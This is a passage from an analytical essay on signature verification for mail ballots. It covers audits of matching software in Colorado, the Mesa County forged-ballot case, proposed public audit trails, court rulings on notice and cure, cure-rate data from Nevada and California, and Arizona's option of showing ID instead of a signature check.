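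The 2022 audit was better designed in one respect, because the counties tried to hide the original decisions from the auditors, although some found this difficult. Under the software rule, the judges work from a report of signatures that the software accepted, so they know before they look that it accepted every one. Mixing in some flagged signatures would fix this and also show how often the software flags signatures that people consider fine.

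More troubling, auditors in 2022 would have accepted 43 signatures that election judges had rejected. That was nearly four times the number of acceptances they disputed, even though the sample contained fewer rejections than acceptances. The audit didn't change any of the judges' decisions, so these probable mistakes remained unless the voters fixed the problem themselves, as some may have.

People made these decisions, since Colorado doesn't let software reject a ballot, but they still show that an audit does little for a voter if it can't change the decision. The presentation also raised the question of whether counties should check more of the rejections. A county with 500 could check them all. If two people spent two minutes on each, that would take about 33 hours of staff time, and the ballots would still be in their envelopes, so any that were wrongly rejected could still be counted.

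Auditors can be wrong too. The clerks acknowledged in their presentation that no empirical standards existed for evaluating a signature, and described the exercise as auditing the process, not the signature itself. The 43 and the 11 are disagreements between two sets of people, not proven mistakes.

### When the envelope is already open

Colorado counties must separate accepted ballots from their envelopes, and in Weld County judges also shuffle the ballots before scanning them.

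In 2024 a postal worker in Mesa County stole 16 mail ballots, and she and another person voted them under forged signatures, according to the Colorado Department of State's *Mesa County Postal Worker Sentenced in Connection to 2024 Ballot Fraud* (2025). County clerk Bobbie Gross told Hall and Leuallen that the equipment had set aside all 12 of the envelopes then under investigation. But KSUT's *What we know about the voter fraud scheme in Mesa County* (2024) reported that one election judge approved three of them and the county counted those ballots.

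Officials knew which three envelopes had forged signatures but couldn't remove the votes. In Denver7's *At least 12 Colorado voters had their ballots stolen*, Secretary of State Jena Griswold explained that the state constitution guarantees a confidential ballot. The county offered the three voters new ballots, which restored their votes, but the forged ones stayed in the count.

The software did better than the judge in this case, so the case is poor evidence for trusting people over machines. It also shows what an audit of software alone can miss. Colorado's software audit could not have included the three envelopes, because the machine hadn't accepted them. A 2% sample of the judge's decisions would have had about a 6% chance of including at least one of them. The scheme came to light because the county had questioned the signatures on other stolen ballots and some voters learned that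 the county was processing ballots they had never received.

*12 Colorado mail ballots were stolen and filled out* (Hanson, 2024) reports that one of those voters got a message that the county had accepted a fourth forged ballot and contacted the office in time to stop it from being counted. Evidently, a county can still trace a ballot for some time after accepting its envelope.

Counties could make better use of that time by keeping each day's accepted envelopes sealed until the auditors had finished with the sample. If the auditors found an envelope that had been wrongly accepted, the county could pull it and recheck the rest of that day's batch by hand. The delay would hardly matter for ballots that arrive a week early, but it would slow the count of those that arrive on Election Day, a delay that Austria, at least, is willing to accept.

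Colorado's software rule doesn't require counties to wait, and doesn't specify what happens to an envelope that both auditors would have refused. Gross said state law forbids the county to overturn decisions by human judges, even when an audit finds a mistake. A legislature that wanted audits to protect the count would have to change that law as well.

Once workers have opened the envelopes, a bigger audit has limited value. Suppose a county rechecks every envelope after a 40-vote race and finds 100 forgeries. It can't tell which candidate they helped, so it can't calculate the right result. A full hand count settles a risk-limiting audit, but a full signature review might leave a court to choose between a doubtful winner and a new election. Numbering the ballots so that officials could retrieve them would solve this, but it would also let someone find out how each person voted.

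### Who can repeat the check

Anyone watching a risk-limiting audit can look at the same oval as the auditors. Ballots don't normally carry names, so there is little harm in showing them. Signatures identify people, and forgers could use published copies.

Colorado election judges must keep a log of signatures in which they find discrepancies, including the voter's name, the research they did and the final decision, but the log may not contain the signature itself. A 2017 draft rule from the Colorado Secretary of State classified signatures as personal information, along with Social Security and driver's license numbers. An outsider reading the log can see that two judges refused a signature but can't tell whether they were right.

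Under supervised viewing, which North Carolina allowed in its pilot, a suspicious party official could examine 50 envelopes, but a university statistician working from an office could not recheck 3,000 of them or run them through a rival program.

For signatures, an audit mostly replaces trust in the vendor with trust in the auditors. This is an improvement if the auditors come from opposing parties and the vendor has no say in choosing them. But an audit provides less than the German court required for essential steps of an election, and it may not satisfy people who already distrust the county. MIT Election Lab found very little research on whether audits raise confidence in elections.

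### What an adequate audit trail would contain

Outsiders need enough information to tell whether an audit found no problems because the software is good or because the audit was careless. That is more information than Colorado's rule requires, but most of it would not expose anyone's signature or the vendor's code.

| Record | Who could see it |
|---|---|
| Software version, threshold, and who chose the threshold and when | Everyone, before voting starts |
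| For each envelope: the score, the type and age of the reference signature, whether software or people decided, and the result | Everyone, under random codes and with ages in broad ranges |
| The envelope signature and every reference signature used | The voter, party observers under supervision, and experts appointed by a court |
| How the county drew the audit sample, each auditor's separate decision, and what then happened to the envelope | Everyone, without names or signatures |
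| Results of tests on signatures known to be genuine or forged | Everyone |
| Each time the county stopped using the software, with the cause and the repair | Everyone, within days |
| The model's weights | Independent examiners |

The record for each envelope is the most useful one to publish and the easiest to get wrong. If only three voters in a precinct mailed their ballots on a given day, a neighbour might work out which score belonged to which voter. The county could avoid this by leaving out the precinct and publishing the day's records together.

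People also need to know that the county didn't pick convenient envelopes for the audit. Colorado already addresses a similar problem with vote records under a second Colorado Department of State *Notice of Permanent Adoption* (2025), issued a week after the other one. Counties upload their election-night records along with a hash, a short digital fingerprint that changes if anyone alters the file. A county could publish the hash of each day's coded list of accepted envelopes, then draw the sample with publicly generated random numbers. Anyone could later check that the sample came from the original list without learning any names.

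A county that kept such a trail would make much of its system inspectable, because the public would know the system's rules and have a fair estimate of its error rates. A neural network would still fail under Austria's literal wording. That wording seems too strict for accepting envelopes, provided the county finishes the audit before opening them. Rejection is different because even an excellent 5% sample leaves out 19 of every 20 voters, and a voter whose genuine signature the software rejected would probably be one of them.

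## Whether notice and appeal can replace public inspection

An audit sample misses most of the voters whose genuine signatures were rejected, but the county has all their names and addresses and can write to them. A voter who hears about the problem in time and can prove who they are will have their ballot counted, so they have little reason to care how the software scored the signature. On this view, a county with a good cure process can keep its software closed.

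Notice and appeal are an attractive substitute for public inspection when an envelope is rejected, because a voter's own confirmation and an identity card are much better evidence than another look at the handwriting. But they only work for voters who respond, and many don't.

### Colorado's letter and eight-day limit

Colorado's cure process starts after two judges from different parties agree that the signatures differ. Under the Colorado Revised Statutes, the county clerk then has three days to send the voter a letter, and also an email if the office has an address. The letter explains the discrepancy and includes a form for stating whether the voter returned a ballot. A voter who did must get the form and a copy of their identification to the clerk within eight days after Election Day. The clerk must then count the ballot if it is otherwise valid, and nobody has to compare the signatures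 again.

Voters can also do this by phone. The Journal reported that the voter texts "COLORADO" to a state number, follows a link, enters a voter ID number, signs on the screen and photographs an identification document. The system sends everything to the county clerk. Nearly 52,000 voters cured their ballots electronically between the 2020 general election and the November 2025 election, according to the Colorado Secretary of State.

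The phone option matters because the clerk may send the last letters two days after Election Day. That leaves six days for the post to deliver the letter and return the form.

Florida is stricter, giving voters until two days after the election to respond to a mismatch, according to Democracy Docket's *Florida Signature Mismatch Cure*. Someone who learns of a mismatch the day after the election therefore has about a day to respond. This is still an improvement on the old deadline, which fell before the election and led to one of three federal cases about rejecting signatures without proper notice.

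### What the federal courts required

*Saucedo v. Gardner* (2018), from the U.S. District Court for the District of New Hampshire, is the most thorough of the three. New Hampshire had local election moderators compare the signature on each absentee voter's application with the one on the envelope. A moderator's decision was final, and nobody told the voter about it. Voters could look up the result on a state website, but only for 90 days after the election. In 2016 moderators rejected 275 of 78,430 absentee ballots (0.35%) for mismatched signatures, including one cast by Mary Saucedo, who is blind.

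Judge Landya McCafferty applied the Supreme Court's usual due process test, which weighs what the person stands to lose against the government's interests and considers how likely a mistake is and how much an extra safeguard would help. She gave the right to vote great weight. The rejection rate was low, but moderators had no training in handwriting and no practical standard for telling normal variation in one person's writing from the writing of someone else. Phoning voters would take little work, since 74% of polling places had rejected no signatures and only five of 318 had rejected ten or more.

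The state argued that the check prevented fraud. It cited one case of absentee fraud in 2012 and another in 2016, but signature matching had uncovered neither. The plaintiffs estimated that about 740 people had lost their votes because of the check over three general elections. McCafferty struck down the requirement and permanently barred the state from enforcing it.

She called the comparison an "opaque, unreviewable process," although moderators carried it out at the polling place, where anyone could watch. The absentee voter wasn't there and didn't know that anything was wrong, so being able to watch a decision doesn't replace notice either.

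Georgia told voters when it had rejected their ballots, and let them try again by mail or in person. But the Eleventh Circuit's *Georgia Muslim Voter Project v. Kemp* (2019) explains that the state gave voters a hearing before rejection for some other problems, but not for a mismatched signature. In October 2018 a district court found that this probably violated due process, and ordered notice and a chance to be heard before any rejection. Trying again by mail is a weak remedy, because officials may compare the new signature with the same one on file.

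The injunction in *Martin v. Kemp* and a companion lawsuit also covered applications for absentee ballots. It barred officials from rejecting an application over a perceived signature mismatch and required them to send the voter a provisional ballot and explain how they would review it. Georgia later changed its law to let voters cure a signature problem until the end of the provisional ballot period, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Martin v. Kemp* (2024).

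In Florida in 2018, the deadline to cure a signature mismatch could pass before anyone had examined the ballot. Mail ballots were due by 7 p.m. on Election Day, but voters had to cure a mismatch by 5 p.m. the day before, and county boards didn't have to start examining ballots until noon on the day after the election. Patrick Murphy, a former member of Congress, learned of his mismatch too late to fix it. A district court gave voters in his position 48 hours to cure, but refused to order the state to count every ballot it had rejected for a mismatch.

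The Eleventh Circuit's *Democratic Executive Committee of Florida v. Lee* (2019) left that order in place during the appeal. The majority saw no conflict between preventing fraud and letting voters respond, because a voter who proves their identity hasn't committed the fraud that the signature check is meant to stop. The court was ruling on an emergency request, so it decided only that the order's opponents hadn't shown they were likely to win.

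A footnote in the Florida ruling comes closest to the claim that a cure process can replace inspection. Florida's counties each applied their own standards to signatures, and the majority thought an effective cure process should relieve some of the resulting burden on voters. The same reasoning would apply to closed software, whose standards voters can't see.

All three cases were about decisions by people, but a machine that rejected ballots without notice would be at least as hard to defend. None of the courts ordered officials to tell voters exactly what was wrong with their signatures.

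### How many voters respond

Nevada publishes unusually detailed figures. The Nevada Secretary of State reported these unaudited totals for the 2024 general election:

| Voters | Ballots needing a signature cure | Cured | Share cured |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Democratic | 11,149 | 9,375 | 84% |
| Republican | 8,186 | 5,929 | 72% |
| Other | 13,483 | 8,340 | 62% |
| All | 32,818 | 23,644 | 72% |

The remaining 9,174 ballots didn't count. One likely reason for the differences is that parties follow up with their own supporters, while voters who belong to neither major party may hear only from the county.

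Cure rates also varied by county. The two largest counties, Clark and Washoe, had rates of 67% and 86%, while Lyon's was 48%. Nye County reported that more than a tenth of its returned ballots needed a cure and that 96% of those were cured. These figures are so unlike the other counties' that Nye may have been counting something different. The 35% that All Voting Is Local gave for Washoe in 2024 presumably refers to that year's primary, when fewer voters may have responded.

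In two large California counties, fewer than half of the voters responded successfully in November 2024. Contra Costa County sent 5,654 letters and received 2,523 cures, or 45%, according to the California State Senate's *Signature Curing in Contra Costa County*. In Orange County the rate was about 49%, and it depended heavily on age. Figures published by the California State Senate allow a comparison of the youngest and oldest voters there:

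| Age | Ballots challenged | Challenged ballots cured | All ballots challenged and never cured |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| 18–21 | 5.9% | 41% | 3.5% |
| 65 and over | 0.8% | 62% | 0.3% |

The last column is calculated from the other two. The county challenged the youngest voters' ballots about seven times as often as the oldest voters', but after the cure period the youngest were about 11 times as likely to have lost a vote this way. The cure process saved votes in every age group but widened the relative gap between young and old. Colorado's phone system should suit young voters better than a paper form. The state promotes it partly for them because they have fewer signatures on file, according to the Colorado Secretary of State's *TXT2Cure Program Available for Colorado Voters for the State Primary Election* (2024).

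Some people presumably never open the letter, and others may decide one vote isn't worth the trouble. Joshua Kamalo, a Maui voter whose daughter and coworkers also received letters, had to get through traffic and find parking at the county office to sign a statement. He told McAvoy and Alexander (2024), in *The rise of mail-in voting comes with a price*, that he probably wouldn't have bothered if a local council race hadn't been so close.

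Early letters seem to work better than late ones. Orange County sent 10,653 letters after Election Day, and 38% led to a cure. Its other totals imply a rate of about 59% for letters sent earlier. Part of the difference may be that voters who return ballots at the last minute are also slower to answer letters. In Contra Costa County, certifying the results later saved only 71 ballots. If a county has to choose, checking envelopes sooner may save more ballots than extending the deadline.

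### The valid votes that a cure process loses

Suppose a county sends 8,000 notices, 7,200 of them to genuine voters. If 60% of those voters cure their ballots, the county counts 4,320 valid ballots and rejects 2,880. These rates are assumptions, but they aren't extreme. At Nevada's overall cure rate of 72%, the county would reject about 2,000 valid ballots, and at Contra Costa's 45%, nearly 4,000.

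If nobody cures the other 800 ballots, the county ends up rejecting 3,680, and 78% of those are valid. Its published cure rate is 54%, which is lower than the rate among genuine voters because the total includes people who had no right to cure.

The county could halve its loss to 1,440 ballots by raising the cure rate among genuine voters from 60% to 80%, or by sending them half as many notices. To send fewer, it has to know how often its software and reviewers make mistakes, and why. A cure process therefore makes error rates less urgent for voters who respond to their notices, but no less important for everyone else.

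Even a small loss of ballots can matter in a local race. McAvoy and Alexander reported that nine votes decided a 2024 city council contest in North Las Vegas. Across Clark County, 7,544 ballots went uncured in that election, though only some would have come from North Las Vegas.

### Proving identity and contesting a decision

A Colorado voter who sends in identification isn't really filing an appeal, and needs to know only that there is a problem and how to fix it by the deadline.

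A voter who has missed the deadline or has no accepted identification can only argue that the signature was good enough all along. To do that, they need to see both signatures and know what standard officials applied and who made the decision. New Hampshire's election manual told moderators to be prepared to explain to the attorney general's office or a judge which features of a signature had led them to reject it. That instruction was sensible, but the state gave voters no procedure for contesting a rejection, so they had no obvious way to get the explanation.

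Someone who objects to a pattern of decisions needs even more information, because a voter can cure a mismatch at every election without learning what causes it.

A cure process can also weaken a legal challenge to a pattern of rejections. After the Maui council race, which was decided by 97 votes, plaintiffs argued that the county had wrongly rejected hundreds of envelopes. Six voters declared that there was nothing wrong with their signatures, and their lawyer said the county's rejection rate was far above the national average. The state's Supreme Court ruled for the county in December 2024, saying that the clerk had given voters reasonable notice and a chance to correct the problem, McAvoy and Alexander reported. That reasoning is a fair answer to a voter who ignored the notice, but it doesn't explain why the county sent so many notices.

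### What individual cures can't reveal

Each voter sees only the decision on their own ballot, so they can't tell whether rejection rates differ from place to place. In New Hampshire in 2016, moderators rejected 5.21% of absentee ballots for mismatched signatures in one Portsmouth ward and 0.43% in another. State officials could have noticed the difference, but they didn't regularly monitor rejection rates. The U.S. District Court for the District of New Hampshire observed that the lack of notice also made it harder for voters to monitor moderators. Notice can reveal such differences only if someone collects the results from many voters.

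Records of cured ballots are worth collecting, because a voter who proves that they signed an envelope also proves that the mismatch finding was wrong. A county that kept the software's score, the type of reference signature and the reviewers' decision for each cured ballot would soon have hundreds of confirmed false rejections to study. The sample would be skewed towards older voters and people whom a party had contacted, but it would still be some of the best evidence available about real ballots. The county would need to leave out unsigned envelopes, which provide no evidence about signature matching.

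Colorado lacks some of this evidence. In the 2020 general election, voters cured 11,085 ballots by text message, and another 21,838 went uncured, according to Kiowa County Press' *Voting basics*. The Durango Herald reported that the total number of cures is unknown because the state office doesn't track how many ballots counties first reject and later accept. The statewide cure rate is therefore unknown, as is the rate for signatures that a machine failed to match.

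Cures do even less about forgeries that the software accepts. The form with Colorado's mismatch letter lets voters say that they didn't return a ballot, which would expose a forgery, but they get the form only if the signature has failed.

A state could instead message every voter when it accepts their envelope, then wait two days before opening it. One voter in the Mesa County case stopped a forged ballot after getting such a message. These notices would help people who read them and know they haven't voted. They would do little to stop a forger who lives with the voter and controls their phone or email, and the wait would slow the count. A losing candidate couldn't use the notices, since they go to the voter.

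Notice is no use at all for unclear marks, because the ballots are anonymous by the time anyone reads them.

### Arizona's way around the signature

Arizona voters who show identification when handing in their ballot envelope now skip the signature comparison, so they have no score to dispute or mismatch letter to answer. Election offices there check the signatures on ballots dropped off on Election Day only after tallying all the other votes, which can delay the result of a close race, according to Fischer (2026), in *How to get your early ballot counted faster*.

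Hupka reported that more than 75,000 people used the option in November 2026 and that officials disagreed about whether it made the count faster. The state offered it to speed up the count, but its more important benefit for the argument about closed software is that it can prevent both kinds of mistake. A genuine voter can't lose a vote over untidy handwriting, and someone with a stolen ballot would have to show identification in person, which is harder than imitating a signature.

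Showing an ID card at a counter can't replace signature checks altogether. People often vote by mail because they are ill, disabled or away from home, and can't easily show ID in person. Most of the Arizonans who dropped off mail ballots on Election Day didn't use this option, so their envelopes still went through the signature check.

The option is also supposed to be voluntary. In October the ACLU of Arizona (2026) wrote to Maricopa County about two voters who had received confusing instructions at a Phoenix voting center. The group said poll workers had been demanding identification (Note, 2026, *Arizona ACLU says Maricopa County election workers unlawfully demanded ID*). If workers treat the option as a requirement, they could turn away a voter who has a properly signed envelope but left their wallet at home.
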